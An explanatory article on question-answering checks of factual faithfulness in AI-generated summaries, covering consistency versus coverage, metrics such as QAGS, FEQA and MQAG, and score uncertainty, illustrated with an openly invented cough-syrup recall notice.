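# Question-answering checks of factual faithfulness in AI-generated summaries, and their trade-off with compression

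## What does a question-answering check of a summary test?

A question-answering check tests how well a summary conveys its source document. A language model writes questions about one text, and a reader model tries to answer them from the other. The score depends on how many questions the reader model can answer and whether its answers are right. The check's main practical advantage is that it needs no human-written summary for comparison. AI systems now summarise contracts, meetings and patient records on demand, and most of these have no human-written summary.

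Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, trace the idea of checking summaries with questions to James Clarke and Mirella Lapata, who proposed it in 2010 for evaluation by people. Later researchers had programs write the questions. The usual automatic measures count words instead. The most common, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give an example of how this fails. Adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses its meaning but keeps nearly all its words and word pairs.

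Summaries from better models still need checking. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent, which makes thinner content hard to spot by eye.

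An extractive summary copies passages from its source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. How much can go wrong depends partly on which method is used. Copying protects individual facts fairly well but doesn't prevent the summary from leaving out important ones. Rewording can also introduce factual errors. According to *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), most summarisation models were historically extractive; today's language models mostly reword. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that models trained on XSum, a news dataset with heavily reworded summaries, produced a larger share of summaries with factual errors than models trained on the more extractive CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Those were the models of 2021, but rewording still carries this risk.

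### A recall notice and three summaries

For example, an invented 200-word recall notice contains ten facts. It concerns a firm called Tilbrook, which has sold children's cough syrup at twice the dose on the label.

Summary A has 20 words: "On 3 March, Tilbrook recalled bottles of its children's cough syrup because they contain twice the dose on the label."

Summary B has 50 words: "On 3 March, Tilbrook recalled 20,000 bottles of its children's cough syrup because they contain twice the dose stated on the label. Only bottles from batch L47 are faulty. The company has received no reports of injuries so far. Buyers who want a refund must claim it by 30 April."

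Summary C has 100 words and contains every fact except the batch.

| Fact in the notice | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: Tilbrook | present | present | present |
| Product: children's cough syrup | present | present | present |
| Number of bottles: 12,000 | missing | wrong (20,000) | present |
| Date: 3 March | present | present | present |
| Reason: double dose | present | present | present |
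| Faulty batch: L47 only | missing | present | missing |
| How the fault came to light: a laboratory check | missing | missing | present |
| Injuries: none reported | missing | present | present |
| Refund deadline: 30 April | missing | present | present |
| Countries of sale: Ireland and Denmark | missing | missing | present |
| Compression ratio | 10× | 4× | 2× |
| Length fraction | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

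The last two rows give the same information in two ways. The compression ratio is the length of the source divided by the length of the summary, so 10× means the summary is one tenth as long as the source. The length fraction is the inverse. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) defines the compression ratio this way, with length measured in words. In its collection of 1.3 million news articles and summaries, the average article has 659 words and the average summary has 27, a ratio of about 25×. Liu and colleagues use the term the other way round, so a lower ratio in their paper means a shorter summary. A "compression ratio" of 0.1 in one paper can therefore describe the same text as a ratio of 10 in another.

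### Consistency and coverage

Faithfulness is how truly a summary conveys its source, and it has two parts. Consistency is the degree to which the source supports the content of the summary. Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary preserves. Both become simple fractions once someone has broken the texts into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim and make sense alone. The annotation instructions in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) have people count them like this:

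consistency = facts in the summary that the source supports ÷ all facts in the summary

coverage = key facts of the source that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts of the source

Summary A contains four facts, all correct, so its consistency is 4/4 and its coverage 4/10. But a parent with a bottle in the cupboard cannot tell from it whether that bottle is one of the dangerous ones. Summary C doesn't tell the parent either, yet it scores 9/9 and 9/10, because these fractions give the batch no more weight than the countries of sale. Summary B contains eight facts, seven of them correct, so its consistency is 7/8 and its coverage 7/10. A summary can also cover all ten subjects and still contain an error, as would a copy of the whole notice with 12,000 changed to 20,000.

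An omission is a fact in the source that the summary leaves out, like the batch in Summary C. An alteration is a fact that the summary changes, like the number of bottles in Summary B. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, and several are alterations: a wrong number, a swapped name, a lost or reversed "not", events in the wrong order. The list also includes dropped qualifiers, which can be either omissions or alterations. Leaving out the batch number is an omission as long as the rest of the summary remains true. If the summary also warned that every bottle of Tilbrook's syrup is faulty, the missing qualifier would be an alteration.

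A summary can also add information that the source lacks. Laban and colleagues count any such addition as inconsistent, even if it is true, and call a summary with correct outside information "accurate but inconsistent". This strict rule seems right for a recall notice, since a reader takes the summary as an account of the notice. Liu and colleagues object that the rule is unfair to human writers, who often add background on purpose. On SciNews, a dataset of science news where the task invites explanation of technical terms, human summaries scored below the average of the five models when only the source counted as evidence. The human summaries' scores recovered when the raters' tools could use outside knowledge.

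Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency alone. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence is factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the details. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it. Summary A passes both tests. Grusky and colleagues also use "coverage" differently, for the share of a summary's words that come from passages copied from the article. This measures extractiveness, not whether the summary includes the important facts.

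Real summaries can score well on one part of faithfulness and poorly on the other. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, had eight models summarise 445 contracts. For every model, the share of faithful facts was between 0.95 and 1.00, while coverage of the contracts' facts was between 0.06 and 0.20. GPT-4o had the best faithfulness score, 1.00, and the worst coverage. The coverage figures are less alarming than they look, because the denominator includes supporting details that a good summary should drop. But GPT-4.1-mini covered more than three times as many facts as GPT-4o on the same contracts, a difference that can't be seen from a consistency score alone.

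In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commenting on 147 AI summaries of patient records also mentioned missing information more often than false information, 46 times compared with five. In one of the five cases, the summary had clearly altered the record, describing a severe heart-valve narrowing as moderate. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could take in only a few notes at a time, so the count of omissions may be a poor guide to current systems. However, a later experiment suggests that the older model was not the only reason for the omissions. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed a list of possible omissions for each. The summaries had an average of 5.6 omissions each that at least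 one clinician confirmed as clinically meaningful.

Lin and colleagues point out that counting omissions requires judging both whether a piece of the record belongs in a summary and whether the summary covers it. Most of a record does not belong in a summary. When they used GPT-5-mini to match 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written, 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart and only 5.9% appeared directly. A coverage score is therefore only as good as the list of important facts behind it. The recall example provides a list of ten, but real documents don't come with one.

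### Why the direction of the questions matters

A source question comes from the source, and the reader model looks for its answer in the summary. A summary question comes from the summary and is checked against the source in the same way. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses source questions to measure coverage and summary questions to measure consistency. The recall notice shows why the two kinds of question are not interchangeable.

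A natural source question, "Which batch is faulty?", reveals the omission because Summaries A and C contain no answer to it. No summary question could have revealed it, because Summary C contains nothing about batches for a model to ask about. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the general difficulty that an omission, unlike a false claim, leaves no text to inspect.

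Suppose Summary B also contained an invented sentence about a fine for Tilbrook. The notice never mentions a fine, so no source question would be about one. A summary question would be ("How large was the fine?"), and the reader model would find no answer in the notice. Both kinds of question can detect an altered fact. "How many bottles did Tilbrook recall?" can come from either text, and the answer is 12,000 in the notice but 20,000 in the summary. But a check that uses source questions only to test answerability, which is whether a text contains enough to answer a question at all, will accept the wrong answer and put Summary B's coverage at 8/10 instead of 7/10.

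Scialom and colleagues describe the two directions with terms used for search engines. Summary questions measure precision, the share of the summary's content that is sound, and source questions measure recall, the share of the content that belongs in the summary and appears there. Either score is easy to raise on its own. A summary that said only "Tilbrook recalled cough syrup" would have perfect consistency. A word-for-word copy of the notice would have perfect consistency and perfect coverage, so neither score means much unless the summary's length is reported with it.

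### Other methods, and how to judge a metric

Two other automatic methods compare a summary with its source without asking questions. One is embedding similarity. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method measures how close the two lists are. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) uses the common measure, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

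One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. An entailment check uses a model to decide whether the source entails a statement in the summary, contradicts it, or does neither.

To test whether these metrics are reliable, researchers usually compare their scores with human judgements, which is called meta-evaluation. One common measure is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. Suppose readers rate Summaries A, B and C at 1, 2 and 5 for completeness. Their coverage scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 follow the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.92, because the ratings jump between B and C while coverage rises only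 a little. Kendall's correlation, also common, counts the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order. *AllSummedUp* (2025) finds no agreement in the field on which to use, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on whether it is calculated over systems or single summaries. SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings, covers 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles. *CHI* (2026) distinguishes correlation over the 16 system averages, which shows whether a metric can pick the better system, from correlation over the 1,600 single summaries, which shows whether it can flag a bad one. A metric can do well at the first task and poorly at the second because averaging removes much of the noise.

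Scialom and colleagues used SummEval to test the two directions of questioning, summary by summary. Scores from summary questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the experts' ratings for consistency and 0.22 with those for relevance, SummEval's term for the balance of important and excess information. For scores from source questions, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.38. The direction of questioning therefore affects which part of faithfulness the check measures, but it only partly separates the two, and none of the correlations is strong.

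When the human judgement is yes or no, metrics are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of consistent summaries that the metric passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. On the dataset with the highest share, a program that passed every summary would have an ordinary accuracy of 90.6%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

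Even judges with the same balanced accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested two automatic judges on claims from ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, and both had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4-turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones. For the other judge, Bespoke-7B, these rates were nearly reversed. Someone checking recall notices, where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, would have good reason to prefer Bespoke-7B.

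## How are questions from the source answered from the summary?

Calculating a score from source questions is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to choose which facts to ask about, recognise when the summary contains no answer, and decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

### From facts to questions

The first step is to choose the facts. *SAUCE* (2026) describes a method for checking summaries of conversations. In that paper, a model told to list every fact in a ten-minute recording often produced over 100. The method therefore asks for only the N most important facts, where N depends on the length of the conversation and the intended compression. The model's choice varies from run to run, so the method repeats the extraction five times and joins the lists. A fact that appears in all five runs presumably counts five times as much as one that appears once.

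*Beyond Precision* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting facts from documents. Each fact has to make sense on its own, add something new and be specific. The prompt also favours unusual facts, which suits an encyclopaedia article better than a recall notice, where routine details like a batch number matter most. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method avoids this problem by testing one given fact at a time and leaving the choice of facts to the user.

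The second step is to write a question for each fact. A good question has one right answer and reveals no other facts. "Why did Tilbrook recall 12,000 bottles on 3 March?" reveals the maker, the number and the date. A reader model with Summary B, where the number is 20,000, might also mark this question unanswerable, and the summary would then lose two points for one wrong number. Questions can also reveal each other's answers if the reader model receives them in one list, as it does with Nguyen and colleagues' prompt. "Which batch of Tilbrook's syrup is faulty?" contains the answer to "Which company issued the recall?" Asking the questions one at a time avoids this but takes more model calls.

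Older question-writing programs picked a phrase in the text, and a trained model wrote a question that the phrase would answer. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020), which introduced the QAEval metric, tested how much content such questions miss. It used the Pyramid method, in which people break several human-written summaries into small units of content and weight each unit by importance. Questions about named entities, such as people and organisations, covered 57% of the units. Questions about short noun phrases covered 91%, but required about 29 questions per text instead of 12. In the recall notice, questions about people, organisations and places would cover Tilbrook and the two countries of sale, but nothing about the dose.

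These programs also copied most of the original sentence into each question. Even so, QAEval's rankings of summarisation systems agreed slightly better with human ratings when a program wrote the questions than when an expert did. The QAEval paper suggests that the extra words helped the reader model find the right passage. But a question that reveals other facts is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the summary kept one particular fact.

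The third step is to try answering each question from the source and drop any that the source doesn't answer. Without this step, if a model wrote "Which shops sold the syrup?", every summary would lose a point over information that the notice never contained. DeepEval's *Summarization*, a manual page for a software library that tests language models, describes answering every question from both the source and the summary. Mastra's *Summarization scorer*, from a toolkit for building AI agents, lists no such step and relies on the model to write only questions that the source answers with "yes".

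### Answering without the source

The reader model then receives the summary and the questions, but not the source. If it also had the recall notice, it could answer "L47" to the question about the batch, and the score would not reflect the omission in Summary A. Mastra makes this step a separate model call for this reason. Withholding the source doesn't help when the reader model can answer from its training, but that can't happen in this example because the recall is invented.

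The reader model also needs a way to give no answer. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) used a reader trained on the 2016 version of SQuAD, a set of answerable questions about Wikipedia articles. Such a reader always returns some phrase, so given Summary A and the question about the batch, it might return "3 March".

QAEval's reader was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes unanswerable ones, so it could leave a question unanswered. Its score for telling answerable from unanswerable questions fell from 92 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0 to 75 on CNN/DailyMail summaries and 52 on TAC 2008, a collection of summaries that each cover several news articles. Current language models need no special training to leave questions unanswered. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the model to return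 "UNANSWERABLE" if the summary lacks the information, and not to infer anything.

The next step compares the reader model's answer with the answer from the source. The older method counts shared words. Precision is the share of words in the reader's answer that also occur in the expected answer, recall is the share of words in the expected answer that the reader's answer contains, and the F1 score combines them:

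F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reader model answers "twice the dose" when the expected answer is "double dose", and "20,000 bottles" when the expected answer is "12,000 bottles". If "the" is ignored, each answer shares one of its two words with the expected answer, so both have an F1 of 0.5, even though only the first is correct.

Scoring answers by F1 was a serious weakness in practice. On TAC 2008, the average F1 was 47 out of 100 for answerable questions that the question-answering model attempted, but a human annotator judged 84% of the same answers correct. When people both answered the questions and compared the answers, QAEval's correlation with human ratings of single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58, close to the Pyramid method's 0.63. The sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that quizzing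 a summary was a sound approach limited by the models of 2020.

### Right, wrong or unanswerable

A right answer means the summary kept the fact that the question tests, a wrong answer means it altered the fact, and "unanswerable" means it omitted the fact. The score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. The table shows the outcomes for the recall notice, with weights for a second version of the score.

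| Question | Answer in the notice | Weight | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which company issued the recall? | Tilbrook | 4 | right | right | right |
| What is the product? | children's cough syrup | 4 | right | right | right |
| How many bottles does the recall cover? | 12,000 | 1 | unanswerable | wrong | right |
| What is the date of the recall? | 3 March | 1 | right | right | right |
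| What is the reason for the recall? | double dose | 4 | right | right | right |
| Which batch is faulty? | L47 only | 4 | unanswerable | right | unanswerable |
| How did the fault come to light? | a laboratory check | 1 | unanswerable | unanswerable | right |
| How many injuries have people reported? | none | 1 | unanswerable | right | right |
| What is the deadline for refunds? | 30 April | 1 | unanswerable | right | right |
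| In which countries was the syrup on sale? | Ireland and Denmark | 1 | unanswerable | unanswerable | right |
| Plain score | | | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Weighted score | | | 13/22 = 0.59 | 19/22 = 0.86 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

Summary B fails three questions, but the failures need different repairs. An editor has to correct the number of bottles, but may decide that the laboratory check and the countries aren't worth adding. Mastra's scorer marks each question true or false, depending on whether the summary answers it. Summary B would still score 0.70, but the editor would have to read the written reason for each verdict to tell the three failures apart.

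Ip's *A Step-By-Step Guide to Evaluating an LLM Text Summarization Task* describes a version for DeepEval that distinguishes contradictions from omissions. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "idk" (I don't know). The answer based on the source should always be "yes", so a "no" based on the summary indicates a contradiction and an "idk" indicates an omission. Both lower the score by the same amount.

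Nguyen and colleagues merge right with wrong instead. Their coverage score tests only answerability, so Summary B gets 0.80.

Even with all three outcomes, an error by the reader model can look like a property of the summary. The question about injuries is particularly risky because its correct answer is "none". Summary A doesn't mention injuries, and the reader model might infer from this that there were none. Summary A would then get a point for a fact it doesn't contain.

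### Giving important questions more weight

A weighted score makes the missing batch number cost Summary C more:

weighted coverage = total weight of the questions with right answers ÷ total weight of all questions

In the table, the maker, product, reason and batch each have a weight of 4 because a parent needs them to recognise a dangerous bottle and know what is wrong with it. The other six facts each have a weight of 1. With these weights, Summary C's score falls from 0.90 to 0.82, while Summary B's rises from 0.70 to 0.86 and overtakes it.

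This order depends on the weights. If the four essential facts had a weight of 3, Summaries B and C would tie at 0.83, and with any lower weight C would come first. Nothing in the notice determines the correct weight, so a weighted score means little without the weights. And 0.82 still looks like a good score for a summary that doesn't tell parents which bottles are dangerous, so for a fact this important, a pass-or-fail rule seems safer than a weight.

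Nguyen and colleagues have a language model write 6 to 12 questions and rank them by importance, so the score can be limited to the top few. With just the four essential questions, Summary B would score 4/4, and Summaries A and C would each score 3/4. QAEval's published formula is a plain average, although Nguyen and colleagues credit it with importance weighting.

DeepEval's users can supply their own questions. This may be the most practical solution for someone who summarises recall notices every week, since they can ask about the batch every time.

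### Question formats

The same fact can appear in four kinds of question.

| Format | Question about the batch | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Which batch is faulty? | very low |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Only bottles from batch ___ are faulty. | very low |
| Multiple-choice | Which batch is faulty: L45, L46, L47 or L48? | 1 in 4 |
| Yes/no | Is L47 the only faulty batch? | 1 in 2 |

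Open questions are the strictest test of the summary, because they contain no hint of the answer. Their answers are also the hardest to compare.

A program can easily make fill-in-the-blank questions. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, made them by removing one name at a time from human-written summaries. The sentence "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL" produced three questions, one for each team and one for the league. A summary that left out this result would therefore fail three questions instead of one, which gives the result unintended extra weight.

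Multiple-choice answers are simple to compare, but someone has to invent plausible wrong options. If the options for the number of bottles were 8,000, 12,000 and 15,000, a reader model given Summary B would find no match for the summary's 20,000. It would have to guess unless it could also choose "none of these" or "the text doesn't say".

Current tools often use yes/no questions. The *Summarization Score* in Ragas, another software library for testing AI systems, is described as extracting key phrases from the source and turning them into questions whose answer is always "yes". Ip argues that such questions remove randomness from the evaluation. They make answers trivial to compare, but the model's choice of questions is still partly random, and DeepEval's manual calls its generated questions "less deterministic" than questions from the user.

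If every right answer is "yes", a reader model that tends to answer "yes" will pass bad summaries. Mixing in questions with the answer "no" would expose such a model, but these questions can miss errors in a summary. For example, the notice and Summary B both lead to "no" for "Did Tilbrook recall 15,000 bottles?", so the answers match even though Summary B has the wrong number. A "yes" question about 12,000 bottles would have caught the error.

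### From reading tests to language models

The method began as a reading test for people. Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, found no difference in comprehension between people who read a full document and people who read a condensed version. The questions came from a standard admissions test for business schools. Some participants saw only the questions, as a control for guessing and general knowledge. The same control would be just as useful when a model answers the questions. Morris and colleagues concluded that condensed texts can be as informative as the original, but the result doesn't fully support this, because a test with only eight questions per passage can easily miss a moderate loss of information.

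*The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes a larger evaluation that the US government ran in 1998. Evaluators wrote questions on three topics, marked the passages in the source articles that answered them, and judged each answer in a summary as correct, partially correct or missing. An answer with too little context counted as partially correct, and one with misleading context counted as missing. The strict score counted only correct answers, while the lenient score added half a point for each partially correct one. If Summary C ended with "batch L47" and no explanation, its strict score would be 0.90 and its lenient score 0.95.

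A program that measured the overlap between the summaries and the marked passages gave scores that correlated with the evaluators' scores at above 0.97. This worked because nearly all the systems copied passages from the source. Once summarisation models began to reword their sources, scoring programs needed some capacity for reading comprehension.

Eyal and colleagues automated the reading in 2019 with APES, which gives a trained reader model the fill-in-the-blank questions and reports the percentage it answers correctly. The reader's mistakes limited the score. Even with the human-written summaries from which the questions came, the reader answered only 85.5% correctly, where a perfect reader would have answered them all. APES correlated at 0.61 with Pyramid scores, hardly better than the 0.60 of the best version of ROUGE. They also had to restrict this comparison to articles about investigations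 and trials, because summaries on the other topics contained fewer than one name on average.

APES takes its questions from a human-written summary. Later that year, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues removed the need for one with SummaQA, which takes its questions from the source article. One version of SummaQA scores answers by F1, and another uses the probability that the reader model gives to the right answer. On 300 news summaries, the Spearman correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.20 for the F1 version, 0.31 for the probability version and 0.18 for ROUGE. But the probability version also had a correlation of 0.33 with readability, so its scores may partly reflect clear writing rather than the presence of facts.

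In 2020, QAEval returned to generating questions from human-written summaries. The advantage is that a person has already decided which facts are important, but if that person left out a fact, such as a batch number, no question will cover it. QAEval measures agreement with another summary, and only indirectly coverage of the source. A year later, QuestEval went back to generating questions from the source, and also generated them from the summary being evaluated.

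General-purpose language models have since replaced the specialised parts. QAEval needed one model trained on 55,000 question-answer pairs to write questions and another trained on SQuAD 2.0 to answer them. Mastra uses a single model for the whole evaluation, which takes three calls and includes checking the summary's claims against the source. Questions can now ask "why" and "how" because they no longer have to be about a noun phrase. Such a check is now very easy to set up, but neither Mastra's nor DeepEval's manual page reports how often the verdicts agree with human judgements.

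### How precise is a score from ten questions?

Mastra generates at most ten questions by default, and DeepEval generates five. In the recall example, ten questions cover all the facts, so Summary B's score of 0.70 is exact if the reader model makes no mistakes. Real documents usually contain many more facts than a check has questions, and a different set of questions would give a different score.

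Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is then:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

If Summary B's ten questions were a sample from a much longer notice, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or about 0.145. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.42 to 0.98.

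This formula relies on an approximation that works for large samples. For Summary C it gives an interval from 0.71 to 1.09, although no score can exceed 1, and for a summary with ten right answers it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated results with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a score p from n questions is:

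(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

| Right answers out of ten | Score | Wilson interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Summary A) | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| 7 (Summary B) | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 9 (Summary C) | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

A summary that lacks a quarter of the facts can still get a perfect score on ten questions. For a score of 0.70, a margin of error of about 0.10 in each direction takes around 80 questions, and a margin of 0.05 takes around 320.

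When two summaries are tested on the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Summaries B and C differ on four questions, and C does better on three of them. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in 10 of 16 cases, so the questions don't show that C is better. Summaries A and C differ on five questions, and C does better on all of them, but a split this uneven would still occur by chance in 1 of 16 cases.

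The intervals above also assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. A summary that omits a paragraph loses every fact in that paragraph at once. In an example from Eyal and colleagues, two of the three questions concerned the same fine for two footballers, and the summary that mentioned the fine scored 1.00 while the other two scored 0.33. Miller found that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error. Model-generated questions are also not a random sample. If a model regularly leaves out batch numbers, generating more questions with it may not reveal the gap.

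Averaging over many summaries reduces the random part of the error. QAEval used about 110 questions for each summary in TAC 2008 and over 5,000 for each summarisation system. The F1 version's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for single summaries and 0.90 for systems. Such scores are therefore much more reliable for a developer choosing between two systems than for a parent with one summary of a recall notice.

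## How do questions from the summary catch invented or altered facts?

To write a summary question, a program picks out a phrase, such as "20,000 bottles" in Summary B, and writes a question that the phrase answers: "How many bottles did Tilbrook recall?" The reader model finds "12,000 bottles" in the recall notice, and the mismatch shows that the summary's figure is wrong.

Summary B contains eight facts. If each fact gets one question, the answers from the summary and the notice agree on seven of the eight, so the score equals the summary's consistency of 7/8, or 0.88. Adding an invented sentence about a fine would create a ninth question that the notice doesn't answer, lowering the score to 7/9, or 0.78.

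### QAGS: expected agreement between answers

The metric that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020 is called QAGS, for Question Answering and Generation for Summarization. It defines consistency as the agreement one would expect between answers from the two texts. If X is the source, Y the summary, Q a question and A an answer, then:

consistency = E [ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

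Here p(Q | Y) is the probability that a question-writing model produces the question Q when it has the summary. The term p(A | Q, X) is the set of probabilities that the reader model gives to all possible answers when it has the source, and p(A | Q, Y) is the corresponding set when it has the summary. D measures how similar these two sets are, and E is the average over all questions. For the question about the bottles, the reader would give nearly all the probability to 12,000 when it has the notice and to 20,000 when it has Summary B, so D would be close to 0.

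No program can work through every possible question, and a random sample would have to be large to give a stable estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore use only the most probable questions, accepting some bias in return. They also compare just the reader's best answer from each text instead of all the probabilities. The procedure is:

1. A program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary as answers.
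2. A language model writes ten questions for each, which makes 100 candidates.
3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and any question that the reader model can't answer from the summary itself. The 20 most probable questions remain.
4. The reader model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary.
5. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the two answers, and the average over all questions is the QAGS score.

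If the source has no answer to a question, the overlap is zero, so the invented fine lowers the score. The wrong number of bottles lowers it less, because F1 gives half credit for the shared word "bottles". With that half credit, Summary B would score 0.94 instead of 0.88.

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each sentence of 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSum. The Pearson correlation between QAGS and these judgements was 0.545 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.297 for the best word-counting measure. On XSum it was only 0.175, compared with 0.132 for the best word-counting measure. Squaring these correlations shows that QAGS accounts for about 30% of the variation in the judgements on CNN/DailyMail but only 3% on XSum.

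XSum is hard partly because its summaries are heavily reworded. Each reference summary is also the first sentence of a BBC article, which the dataset removes from the article. Facts such as a person's first name may appear only in that sentence, so Wang and colleagues put it back before testing. The crowd workers also agreed less about XSum. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.34 for XSum and 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail. No metric can correlate strongly with judgements this noisy.

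The number of questions also made a difference. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was 41.2 with 10 questions, 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50.

Wang and colleagues then examined 400 of the questions about XSum summaries by hand. Only 8.75% were nonsense, and another 8.25% made sense but had no answer in the article, usually because the summary contained an invented fact, which is what the check is meant to catch. The largest source of error was the reader model, which gave wrong answers to 1.75% of the questions when it had the summary but to 32.5% when it had the article. In a further 8% of cases, both answers were right but the F1 score did not reflect the match. For example, one question asked where a team had found mummified birds, and the answers were "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt". Both are correct, but they score zero because they have no word in common.

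### Why a copy of the source scores perfectly

The formula gives its highest value when the summary contains only information from the source. Wang and colleagues note that this is trivially true when the summary is the source itself, because the reader answers from the same text both times and gives the same answers. They also expect near-perfect scores for extractive summaries.

Training a summarisation model to get high QAGS scores is a problem because the easiest way to raise them is to copy more of the source and reword less. Wang and colleagues recommend combining QAGS with other metrics, since it measures neither readability nor how much of the source the summary preserves.

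### FEQA: one reading instead of two

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed a similar check in *FEQA*. One of their examples is an article about the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on 5 March 1898. A summarisation model wrote that the person died on that date. Searching the article for the date alone would not reveal the error, because the date appears there as the date of birth. Asking when the person died checks whether the article gives that date for the death.

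FEQA hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and treats the hidden words as the correct answer. A language model trained on QA2D, a dataset that pairs statements with matching questions, turns the rest of the sentence into a question. The reader model then answers from the source only, and F1 measures how closely its answer matches the hidden words. FEQA skips the second reading that QAGS needs, in which the model also answers from the summary, but that reading can reveal questions that make no sense even for the summary they came from.

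FEQA's Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. None of the other metrics tested, including word overlap, embeddings and entailment, correlated significantly with human judgements on XSum. These figures aren't comparable with those for QAGS, because Durmus and colleagues scored single sentences and left out any copied directly from the source. Copied sentences are nearly always correct, so leaving them out makes the test harder.

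A manual check of 100 question-answer pairs again suggested that the reader model was the weaker part of the system. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and suited the hidden answer, but the reader answered only 78% correctly. It made more mistakes on long articles.

### MQAG: comparing probabilities instead of words

QAGS and FEQA both have to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *MQAG*, avoid this with multiple-choice questions. One model writes a question and its answer from the summary, and another adds three wrong options. The reader model gives each option a probability, once with the source and once with the summary. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is:

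distance = ½ × the sum over all options of | P(option | source) − P(option | summary) |

The score is 1 minus the average distance, measured as total variation, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. MQAG therefore follows the QAGS formula more closely than QAGS itself, which uses only the reader's best answers.

Suppose the options for the number of bottles are 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000. With Summary B, the reader assigns a probability of 0.94 to 20,000 and 0.02 to each of the others. With the notice, it assigns 0.94 to 12,000 and 0.02 to each of the others. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is ½ × (0.92 + 0.92), or 0.92, which is close to the maximum of 1.

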